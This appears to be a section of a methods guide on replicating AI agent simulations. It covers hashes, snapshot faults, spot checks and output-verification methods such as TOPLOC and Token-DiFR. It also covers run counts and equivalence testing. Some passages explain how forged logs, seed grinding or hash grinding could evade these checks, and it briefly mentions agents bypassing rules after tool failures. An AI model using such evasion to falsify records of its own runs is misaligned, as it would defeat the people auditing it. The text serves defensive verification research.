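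**Labels with a reconstruction script** suited Subramanian and colleagues because their data raised copyright problems. Their pilot study tested whether simple rules could resolve conflicting code changes by comparing 1,469 conflicting passages with the code that the projects finally used. Keeping the later of the two versions gave exactly the final text in 49.6% of cases. The source dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence, but the code in it belongs to many projects with their own licences, so they withheld the passages until they could clear each project's licence.

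The OSF release has a DOI and includes the results for each passage, the identifiers of the source code and the scripts that fetch it. It separates work on the frozen files, which takes minutes, from the collection of live data, which takes hours and needs GitHub. The program checks the SHA-256 hashes of two input files before the analysis begins, so that nobody unknowingly starts from a newer copy of the dataset.

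Subramanian and colleagues write that none of their scientific claims depends on redistributing the code. That is true of the arithmetic, since anyone can recompute the 49.6% from the released labels. But checking whether the labels are right requires the passages, and fewer of them will remain available on GitHub over time. Authors who use this method should publish a hash of each withheld passage, so that replicators can confirm that a rebuilt passage matches the original. They should also place the full set under controlled access while the sources still exist.

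## What a matching or differing checksum shows

An archived release gives a replicator hashes to compare with new ones. If two SHA-256 values are equal, the bytes behind them were equal too. What this shows about the simulation depends on how the replicator got the second value:

| What the replicator does | What a match shows | What may cause a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes a downloaded file | The copy is the file that the authors listed | A damaged download, a later version, an altered file |
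| Replays the recorded responses | The published code turns these responses into the published states | Different software, an incomplete snapshot, a timestamp in the hash, an edited log |
| Runs the world and the model again | Code, model and settings together lead to the published states | Anything that can upset a replay, or a different model, setting or rounding |
| Only reads hashes in the paper | The authors report a match | The authors made an error and disclosed it |

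State checksums can therefore confirm that a re-run went through the same states as the original, but only for the fields that were hashed. They can't confirm that the code is correct or that the conclusion follows. Suppose the grain store's prompt wrongly gives agent B a limit of three sacks. Every exact re-run will match the original, and in each one agent B will take the three sacks its prompt allows, which the paper reports as a breach.

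### What a match covers

Replicators should check the file hashes first, because anyone who starts from the wrong file may spend days on later mismatches.

It helps to know which part of the work a replay repeated. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns sensor records from buildings into 532 tasks for AI agents and provides three separate replays, none of which calls a model. One selects the tasks again from the prepared data, another recomputes the tools' outputs and the reference answers, and the third rescores the stored agent runs. If the tasks and answers match but the scores don't, the fault is in the scoring.

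The replays reproduced the released tasks byte for byte. To catch errors that the program would repeat every time, Kim and Lee also checked the reference answers for all 89 test tasks separately against the raw sensor data. People replicating a simulation can similarly work through a few days of the log by hand.

A match is most informative after the replicator has run both the world and the model again. Nobody could arrive at the same 64 characters by chance, so the authors must have had a run with these states, though they may have left out 50 others. A replicator who claims a match could have copied the published values, so replicators should publish their own logs too.

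### Hashes that only the authors can check

AstronOS, made by the Chinese company iFLYTEK, is software that carries a task from one model session to the next. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with four simpler methods in 150 runs. On three-step tasks, the software passed 14 of 15 runs, while the other methods together passed two of 60.

The researchers kept a raw record of every run and listed its size and SHA-256 hash in a manifest. When they checked their archive, all 150 files were present and matched the manifest. But the file paths in the manifest point only to the company's internal archive. Outsiders can download the table of results and count the 14 passes, but without access to the tasks, the scoring program or the transcripts, they can't tell whether those runs should have passed.

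Nie and colleagues state these limits. They also disclose that the public manifest lists only two of the three attempts that failed because the model provider lacked capacity. The third appears only in the internal archive, so nobody outside the company could have discovered it.

If iFLYTEK later released the raw files, anyone could use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones in the manifest. However, the researchers would first have to remove internal paths from the transcripts, which would change those files' hashes.

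### Restored copies that agree with each other but not with the run

Replicators often start from a saved snapshot instead of repeating a whole run, so they need to know that the simulation continues from the snapshot as it originally did. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with AgentCE-Bench, an environment in which agents complete tasks by calling tools.

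The researchers took snapshots of 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task sizes, and points one third and two thirds of the way through. A fixed program that knew the right answers, rather than a language model, made the tool calls and repeated each failed call, with at most ten attempts for each item. The environment made calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% in one set of tests and 20% in another. The researchers compared the sequence of successes and failures, the hash of the final state and the final grade.

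In the main version of the test, each state had its own seed, and every process that continued from it started with that seed. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the continuations differed:

| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
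| Five restored copies of one snapshot | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a snapshot restored with its random stream position | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The restored snapshots had the same hashes as the saved ones. The difference came from the random stream that decided which tool calls failed. The snapshot did not include the position in that stream, so each restored copy restarted the stream from its first number.

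Comparing the five copies with each other missed the fault because they all began with the same first number. They had the same failures and ended in the same state, which in many cases was not the state the original run had reached. Without a seed, the copies drew unrelated numbers and disagreed with each other in 17 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher one, so setting the seed had hidden the fault without fixing it.

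Many continuations matched the original run by chance. At the 5% failure rate, a continuation took about seven calls on average, so it had about a 70% chance of meeting no failure, whichever random numbers it used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that two unrelated random sequences would have led to differences in 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one. The measured shares were 38% and 83%, so restoring the seed without the position in the random sequence was hardly better than using unrelated numbers.

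Saving the position and restoring it before each continuation removed every difference. To find such a fault, replicators have to compare a restored snapshot with a run that was never restored, either the original or a replay from the beginning.

The final grade would have hidden the problem. The program repeated failed calls until they succeeded, so each task ended with the same result however many calls had failed. Kim and Lee found a related gap in their own archive, where 123 of the 216 runs that failed the full scoring had still passed the check of the final answer. The final grade can't show what an agent did along the way, such as whether it bypassed a rule after a tool failed, and a safety study may depend on that.

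The experiment covers one benchmark and 24 deliberately chosen states, and the researchers wrote the snapshot code themselves. They chose the main seeded test after seeing the results. That choice did not exaggerate the effect, because the alternative, one fixed seed for all states, gave more differences (18 and 24). The repair does not prove that the snapshot is now complete. AgentCE-Bench's own program runs several tasks at once and lets them share one random stream, so the order in which they draw from it could also matter. The experiment also does not show how a language model would have reacted to the different failures.

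In a second environment, AppWorld, a hash of the restored state did show that the state was wrong. The program had kept old databases in memory and ignored the restored files without reporting an error.

A hash of the inputs would not have revealed this. TRACE, a public dataset of AppWorld runs, rebuilds the world at 590 points by repeating the recorded commands. The hash it checks covers the task, the point in the run and those commands, but not the resulting world. If one of the commands had a random effect, two different worlds would have the same hash.

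### Mismatches with a harmless cause

Replicators should find the cause of a mismatch before they treat it as the authors' error or dismiss it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recomputed six result tables from the TRACE dataset, having decided beforehand that all six must match the published files by SHA-256. Four matched, and in the other two no number differed by more than about 10⁻¹⁵.

The two tables contained intervals computed by random resampling with a fixed seed. The researchers wrongly assumed that the seed was not fixed, so they did not expect identical files and relaxed their rule to accept overlapping intervals. They had also used Python 3.10, although the release required at least version 3.11. With Python 3.12, all six tables matched exactly.

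In this case the relaxed rule did no harm. But a rule that accepts overlapping intervals would also have accepted a small error in the data, so replicators should first try the software versions the authors specify.

Other mismatches occur even with the right software, such as the differing error messages in Thupakula's four inexact replays. Separate hashes for the messages and the world state would show whether only the messages differed.

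### Spot checks of a long run

False states can get into a release by mistake, for example when researchers join logs from two runs after a crash. Dishonest authors can also invent them. A replay detects a change in the world that the recorded responses don't explain, but someone may have edited the responses too. A replicator can test the responses by running the model again. For the hypothetical run with a 70-billion-parameter model, repeating everything would take 120 GPU-hours.

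A spot check repeats only part of the run:

1. The authors publish the starting state and a snapshot for every simulated hour, which divides the 15 days into 360 segments.
2. After the authors have fixed the hash of the whole release, the replicator chooses some segments at random.
3. The replicator loads the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment and runs the world and the model for one simulated hour.
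4. The replicator compares the hash of the resulting state with that of the authors' next snapshot.

Checking 36 of the 360 segments, chosen at random, would take about 12 GPU-hours if the work is spread evenly. If 18 of the 360 are false, the first choice misses them with probability 342/360, the second with probability 341/359, and so on. Multiplying all 36 fractions gives a 14% chance of missing every false segment, so the check finds at least one about 86% of the time. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it is 36/360, or 10%.

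| False segments | 36 checked | 90 checked | 180 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% |
| 18 | 86% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A dishonest author may need to falsify only one segment. For example, the author could change one of agent B's replies from "take 2" to "take 3" and let the simulation continue from there. The other 359 segments would be genuine, since each follows correctly from the snapshot before it. Replicators should therefore also check the segments the finding depends on, such as the one with agent B's first breach.

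The authors must not be able to predict or influence what gets checked. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of strangers' computers. Its checkers test random batches of the strangers' work, pay for valid ones and penalise invalid ones. The strangers don't know which batches the checkers will choose, so they have a financial reason to do all the work honestly.

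If the choice of segments to check is computed from the hash of the release, an author can change an unimportant byte and try again until the sample misses the false segments. With 18 false segments and 36 checks, this would take about seven attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes a way to prove parts of a model's computation, reports an experiment of this kind in which each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker did not have to run the model again. A replicator can prevent this by drawing the numbers after the authors have fixed the hash.

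All these percentages assume that an honest segment can be re-run exactly. The 36 segments contain about 1,000 of the run's 10,000 model calls. If rounding changes one reply in 1,000, an honest run will fail at least one of the 36 checks 63% of the time. An incomplete snapshot can also make honest segments fail.

Whether exact re-runs are possible depends on who runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The test was small, but it suggests that spot checks with exact hashes suit open-weight models run on the replicator's own machines.

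### Checking a model's replies within a tolerance

If exact re-runs fail, a checker can use TOPLOC or DiFR to test whether a recorded reply is close enough to what the model would have produced. Like the earlier check of token probabilities, both methods need the model's weights and process the recorded reply instead of generating a new one, so a rounding difference can't change the words and then the rest of the simulation. Processing a recorded reply is also often three to five times as fast as generating a new one.

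**TOPLOC** (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while it processes text. It stores the 128 largest activations of the last layer after every 32 new tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. Each set takes 258 bytes, so the 3 million tokens written in the invented run would need about 24 MB.

The checker computes the activations again and compares them with the stored ones. A computer stores each as an exponent, which gives its size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit BF16 models, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining numbers differ too much on average. The researchers' tests left a clear gap around that limit:

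| Difference between the original run and the check | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction in the prompt, such as to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes in their tests of TOPLOC. But they chose the limits after analysing the errors in those same tests, so the results do not establish its error rate on other models or GPUs. They expect TOPLOC to have trouble detecting very small changes to a prompt or slight further training of the model. It may distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic only if both sides use the same GPU type and attention software.

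TOPLOC has a more serious weakness against dishonest authors. They could write agent B's reply themselves, feed it into the correct model and store the resulting activations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that such a record would pass perfectly. The record shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

**Token-DiFR**, one of the two methods Karvonen and colleagues developed, checks how the model chose each token. Many inference engines give every possible token a score, add a random number multiplied by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. A checker who has the seed can produce the same random numbers. Here is an invented example at temperature 1:

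| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| "three" | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 |
| "ten" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The checker would choose "two". If the log contains "three", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain, but "ten" would give a gap of 3.80, far too large for rounding to explain. Token-DiFR limits extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with the average from runs known to be honest.

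In tests of three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers limited false alarms to at most 1% when judging detection. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to reveal a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits. Compressing the key-value cache to 8 bits usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The largest model was harder to check across GPU types. The averaged score could not reliably detect that a run used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the standard was honest runs from both A100 and H200 GPUs. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect the difference when both sides used the same GPUs and software.

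A segment of the invented run contains about 8,300 written tokens, which should be enough to detect most of these faults. With a 1% false-alarm rate per segment, however, an honestly reported run of 36 segments would raise at least one false alarm about 30% of the time, so the replicator needs a stricter limit or a second test of every segment that fails. An average over 8,300 tokens can also hide a single forged reply of ten words, so replicators should look at the largest gaps as well, especially in replies that matter to the finding.

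Authors who choose their seeds freely can also cheat by trying seeds until one gives the reply they want. If agent B's model outputs "take 3" in one reply out of 20, an author can try about 20 seeds and record the one that works. The reply would pass Token-DiFR, because the model did produce it with that seed. To rule this out, authors can fix one starting seed in their dated plan and publish the rule that derives each call's seed from it.

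The method also needs a known sampling procedure, and its developers haven't tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens to speed up a larger one. The method needs no seed at temperature 0, but a dishonest provider could exploit this by running the correct model only for those requests.

Without the seed, a checker can still compute how probable each recorded token was. Karvonen and colleagues found that this simpler check needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, such as a compressed model. It is also easy to evade. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average token probability looked normal, the check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

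Their second method, **Activation-DiFR**, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens. Its weakness, like TOPLOC's, is that it doesn't check who wrote the text. It also requires authors to store the activations during the run, whereas Token-DiFR needs only the text, the seeds and the settings, so it can check older runs whose authors didn't plan for this test.

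### Hosted models and cryptographic proofs

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a closed model, because they don't have its weights. They can only test whether the service behaves like the model the provider says it runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes sending many requests for a single token each and using the distribution of the returned tokens as a fingerprint. Such a test describes the service on the day it is run, which may be months after the simulation.

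Even with open-weight models, researchers may be honestly mistaken about which model they ran. According to *One Token Is Enough*, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's weights. Researchers who rent such a service should therefore test it before the run, or their paper may name the wrong model.

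Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular model computed a particular output, so that nobody would have to trust whoever ran it. Generating them is still far too slow for a long simulation. Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to prove one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 3 million tokens of the invented run would take more than 90 years.

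*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. In its test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the sample had three parts. If exactly one part of the computation had been false, the sample would have included it only 1.86% of the time.

For an open-weight model, a replicator can check more by combining a full replay with Token-DiFR. The replay uses exact hashes to test whether every prompt follows from the earlier states and replies. Token-DiFR then tests whether the model would have given the recorded replies to those prompts. Because both work from the recorded text, the replicator can check all 15 days even if a new run would diverge on the first day.

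## Testing the finding when runs diverge

A genuine log from a correctly programmed world may still describe an unusual run. An independent replication shows how often the outcome recurs. Its runs will usually diverge from the original early on, so replicators compare outcomes instead of states, in five steps:

1. State the finding as an outcome that anyone can measure in a new run.
2. Fix the margin within which a new result counts as agreement.
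3. Choose the number of runs.
4. Carry out all the runs with new seeds.
5. Compare the new distribution of outcomes with the original one.

The first three steps belong in a dated plan, so that replicators can't later widen the margin or keep adding runs until they get the result they want.

### Choosing the outcome and the margin

Anyone can check whether all ten agents are dead by day 15, but "this model builds unstable societies" is too vague to test. For the grain store, the outcome could be the share of the 30 days on which agent B takes more than two sacks, with a rule for how to count unreadable replies.

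A coarse outcome measure can make very different runs look alike, as final grades did in the test of restored snapshots. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in coding tasks that a fixed set of tests marks as passed or failed. It notes that steady scores on these tasks show that the scorer is stable, but don't show that the agent does the same thing each time.

The margin depends on how large a difference would change the conclusion. If a breach rate of 15% or 25% would worry readers about as much as the original 20%, a margin of 5 percentage points is reasonable. Random variation limits how narrow the margin can usefully be. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for social simulations, measured this variation using rule-based models with no language model. It ran each model with ten seeds and scored every run against the same reference, which showed how much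 agreement randomness alone allows.

In one game, the runs with language models were closer to the average of the rule-based runs than individual rule-based runs were. A model that always produces a typical outcome can therefore score well even if it varies too little, which is a good reason to compare whole distributions. Random variation also should not set the margin by itself, because a very erratic simulation would make the margin so wide that almost any result would pass.

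### One world is one observation

All ten agents in Emergence World's Grok world died within four days, while all ten in the Claude world survived. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability that chance would divide outcomes at least this unevenly. If the 20 agents were independent, the p-value would be about 0.00001. But the agents in each world shared buildings, laws and credits, and attacked or helped one another, so a single early fire could have affected all ten. The published comparison has one world per condition, and if each world counts as one observation, the p-value is 1.

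A standard formula shows how little extra agents help:

effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of agents in the same world. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 2.0. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a single world, so they need several worlds in any case.

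*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a 50-agent world from the same starting conditions, totaling about 700 simulated hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The agents had no assigned goals and communicated through three simulated social platforms. In every world, most pairs stopped talking and a few formed lasting ties. Pairs that expressed strong and similar emotions at first contact formed lasting ties at 1.24 times the average rate (p = 0.004). The researchers tested this using one value per world, ten in all, instead of treating the 1,225 possible pairs in each world as independent.

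By the study's criterion, 32 of 37 measured parameters were stable across the ten worlds. Some pairs of agents also formed lasting ties in several worlds, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain.

Ten runs from one starting point are evidence only about that starting point. The effect of first contact did not reappear in ten worlds that used another model, Llama 4 Scout. The original configuration was the only one in which particular pairs recurred more often than sociability would explain. To test a general claim about AI agents, replicators therefore have to vary the roles, prompts and models as well as the seeds.

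### How many runs

Suppose a society collapses in all n runs. If the true probability of collapse is q, the chance of this result is q<sup>n</sup>. The lower limit of the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the q at which this chance is 2.5%. For five runs, the lower limit is 48%, because 0.48<sup>5</sup> is about 0.025.

Now suppose a second condition never leads to collapse. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs collapse, and only two of them separate the conditions perfectly. Fisher's two-sided test therefore gives p = 2/20 = 0.10, so three runs each can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even with a perfect result. With four runs each, there are 70 ways, so p = 2/70 = 0.029.

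The table also shows the cost of running both conditions, assuming 15 simulated days per run and the 83 million tokens of the invented run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Runs per condition | 95% interval if all collapse | p-value if the other condition never collapses | Simulated days | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–100% | 1 | 30 | 166 million |
| 3 | 29–100% | 0.10 | 90 | 498 million |
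| 4 | 40–100% | 0.029 | 120 | 664 million |
| 5 | 48–100% | 0.008 | 150 | 830 million |
| 10 | 69–100% | 0.00001 | 300 | 1.66 billion |

With four runs per condition, the result is no longer significant if even one world in the stable condition also collapses, because p rises to 0.14. With five runs per condition, one such exception leaves p just under 0.05, at 0.048. Running the worlds in parallel takes less time but uses the same number of tokens.

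Showing that an outcome almost always or almost never happens takes far more runs. Ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse probability of up to 31%. To conclude that a society collapses more than 90% of the time, replicators would need 36 collapses in 36 runs, which would use about 3 billion tokens.

### How much agent runs vary

These calculations cover outcomes that never vary within a condition, but measurements of real agents show more variation. The largest of these measurements comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with two agent programs and two temperature settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 attempts and used 25.58 billion tokens.

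The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where one model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. A reported improvement of two or three points from single runs could therefore be due to chance.

These gaps are small partly because each score averages 500 separate tasks. Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym program, for example, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A long simulation is more like one task than like 500, because all its events belong to a single history.

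Smaller studies also report results that vary between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times under identical conditions. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. The researchers chose one of the three runs because it resembled their main result, so they may have understated the variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Its developers attribute the difference to the length of the workflow, in which early steps determine which later ones are possible. They picked this task as an illustration, so it does not show how common such large differences are.

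Variation between runs can also be very small. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated the spread of an opinion five times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of the results never exceeded 0.006% of their mean. This test used a small trained network in place of the language model and averaged the results over a billion agents. Neither condition holds for a simulation of ten agents arguing in a town hall, so replicators need a few pilot runs to measure the variation in their own simulation.

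### No significant difference is not agreement

Suppose a society collapsed in all five of the original runs and in three of a replicator's five. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.44, so the difference between the observed rates of 100% and 60% is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the replicator's rate runs from 15% to 95%, so there are too few runs to show either that the rates differ or that they are similar.

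To show agreement, replicators need an equivalence test. They calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the new and the original result, and check whether all of it lies within the margin. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) With a margin of 5 percentage points, the possible results include these:

| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
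|---|---|
| −2 to +4 | The results agree |
| +1 to +4 | The results agree, though there is probably a small difference |
| −4 to +12 | Undecided, though the difference is not significant |
| +7 to +15 | The results disagree |

The number of runs needed depends on how much the outcome varies between them. If agent B broke the rule with a 20% chance each day, independently of other days, its breach rate over 30 days would have a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Because notes and messages link the days, this example assumes a standard deviation of 8 points. If the true rates are equal, the original team and the replicators each need about 45 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates agree within 5 points. With a margin of 10 points, they need about 12 runs each.

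If the original team published only one run, replicators can't compare two distributions, however many runs they add. They can still estimate how often the behaviour occurs and check whether the original run looks typical. Even when both sides have many runs, replicators should plot every run, because two sets with the same average can be distributed very differently. For example, the worlds in one set might have about 50 crimes each, while in the other set half have none and half have 100.

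### Shorter runs, forks and common random numbers

**Shorter runs** are the simplest way to save money, but they are safe only for findings about the period they cover. In Emergence World, the five worlds had diverged within the first week, and the researchers suggest that early behaviour may predict the later outcome. They saw this pattern only afterwards, so it still needs testing. Seven days would have been enough to see the Grok world collapse. In the mixed world, however, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, and a short run might have suggested that it would keep rising.

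**Forks** are several continuations of one saved state. For a 15-day simulation, running the first ten days once and the last five days ten times takes 60 simulated days, while ten complete runs take 150. But all ten forks share the same first ten days. If half the variance in the outcome arises before the checkpoint, their average is only about as precise as that of 1.8 independent runs. Four complete runs would also take 60 days and would be better for estimating how often something happens.

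Forks are more useful for finding out why something happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing a state, changing only the history the agent sees, and comparing the continuations. In the grain store, researchers could delete agent A's note about the breach and see whether A still sends an angry message. But the third sack would still be gone, so this tests only the effect of the note. They would have to fork the run before the breach to measure its full effect.

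Alisch and colleagues used saved states in a similar way. They exchanged memories or role descriptions between copies of 20 pairs of agents. Either exchange moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Such a finding applies to the saved states tested, so researchers should take these states from several worlds. They also need to confirm that a restored snapshot continues as the original run did, since an incomplete snapshot can diverge.

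**Common random numbers** reduce noise when researchers compare two conditions. Both runs in a pair get the same random events, such as harvests and turn order, so a bad harvest affects both conditions equally. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, researchers need 60% fewer runs for the same precision, for example 18 per condition instead of 45.

The correlation between paired runs may fade in a long simulation as the agents' behaviour diverges. The program also needs a separate random stream for each purpose, or one extra draw in one world would shift all its later harvests. Researchers usually can't match the random numbers inside a hosted model. With very few runs and a yes-or-no outcome, pairing can make a result harder to establish. If the two conditions differ in the same direction in every pair, a sign test needs six pairs to give a p-value below 0.05, whereas Fisher's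 test needs four unpaired runs per condition.

### The Judge Agent replication

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports a replication by outsiders. The system uses language models to write simulation code for scientific problems, and its Judge Agent checks the mathematics before and after the code runs. Three researchers at three US universities each received the same version of the code, 12 problem specifications and the general instructions. They ran the problems on an AMD workstation, an Nvidia DGX A100 machine and an Intel cluster. All 12 solutions stayed within their error bounds on all three. The table gives four examples:

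| Problem | Target error | Errors in the three replications | Reported variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granular flow | 0.001 | 0.00070, 0.00074, 0.00072 | ±3% |
| Energy of a helium atom, in millihartree | 1 | 0.38, 0.42, 0.40 | ±5% |
| Turbulent flow | 5% | 3.6%, 4.0%, 3.8% | ±5% |
| Light passing through a slit | 0.00001 | 0.0000015, 0.0000017, 0.0000016 | ±6% |

The targets are tolerances in the sense used in the five steps, but the percentages in the last column are not, because Yang calculated them from the results. The main text summarises the variability as ±0.2 decibels for imaging, ±3% for differential equations and ±5% for problems with random elements. The supplement also lists the ±6% above.

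The replication shows that the package works on other people's computers, which many packages don't. It is only weak evidence that the Judge Agent works on new problems, because the three replicators ran the 12 development problems that Yang had used to design its checks. Yang writes that complete success on these problems is expected and uninformative. A better test used 72 new problems from 12 outside scientists, and the system solved 64 of them (89%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 95%). The replicators did not repeat that test. The interval treats the 72 problems as independent, although each scientist supplied six.

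The replicators also started from finished specifications, so they did not test the stage in which a language model writes the specification. When Yang gave the system 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, the model wrote incorrect equations for four. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the system's model, but the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear which one the replicators used. Yang founded the company that develops the system and discloses this as a significant conflict of interest.

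### Whether exact determinism is the right aim

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making exact repetition the main goal, because a single fixed reply hides the others the model could have given. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time, distributional reproducibility means different outputs keep the same frequencies, and semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same even if the words change. They consider the last two more important, and report that tests with one fixed output underestimate rare but dangerous replies.

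If agents do something harmful in 2% of runs, a single run has a 98% chance of missing it, and repeating that run exactly won't reveal it. It takes 149 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Reducing a model's randomness to make runs repeatable can also change how well it performs. In the SWE-bench study, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 with the simpler agent program, but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference.

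But this is mainly an argument against temperature 0 and against drawing conclusions from one run. Researchers can sample at a normal temperature, use 50 seeds, and still make each run repeatable with batch-invariant kernels. They can then see the spread of behaviour and replay any run that went wrong. Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, for checking that an update has not changed a program, and for some scientific audits.

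When money is short, the choice between deterministic runs and a larger number of ordinary ones should depend on the purpose. Someone who suspects that agent B's breach came from a bug needs to repeat that run exactly, but extra runs are more useful for estimating how often B breaks the rule. If deterministic mode adds 34% to the cost, a budget for ten deterministic runs would pay for 13 ordinary ones.

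### What the replication report should contain

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a standard record of a study's question, hypotheses, predictions, starting state, runs, outputs and evaluation. A replication report needs these items and several more:

- **The original finding**, with the DOI of the exact release, and the outcome that represents it.
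- **The plan**, with its date, the margin, the number of runs and the rule for stopping.
- **What the replicators reused and what they made themselves**, and any help they got from the original authors.
- **Every difference from the original**, including the model version, settings, software, hardware and dates of the runs.
- **Every run they started**, with its seed, length, cost and outcome, including pilot runs.
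- **The comparison**, with intervals, a plot of all the runs, and a conclusion of agreement, disagreement or undecided.
- **The logs and analysis code**, archived under a DOI of their own.

Failed and partial runs belong in the list because leaving them out can change the result. Suppose replicators start ten runs. Six collapse, two survive to day 15, and two stop on day 9 when the model provider fails. Without the two partial runs, the collapse rate is 75%. Counting them as survivors gives 60%, and counting them as collapses gives 80%. The report should give all three figures and name the one the plan specified.

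The reason for each failure also matters. A provider's outage is probably unrelated to what the agents did. But if runs stop because the agents' histories no longer fit in the model's context window, the missing worlds may be the ones in which the agents talked or fought the most. If replicators restart a stopped run from the beginning, the report should list both attempts.
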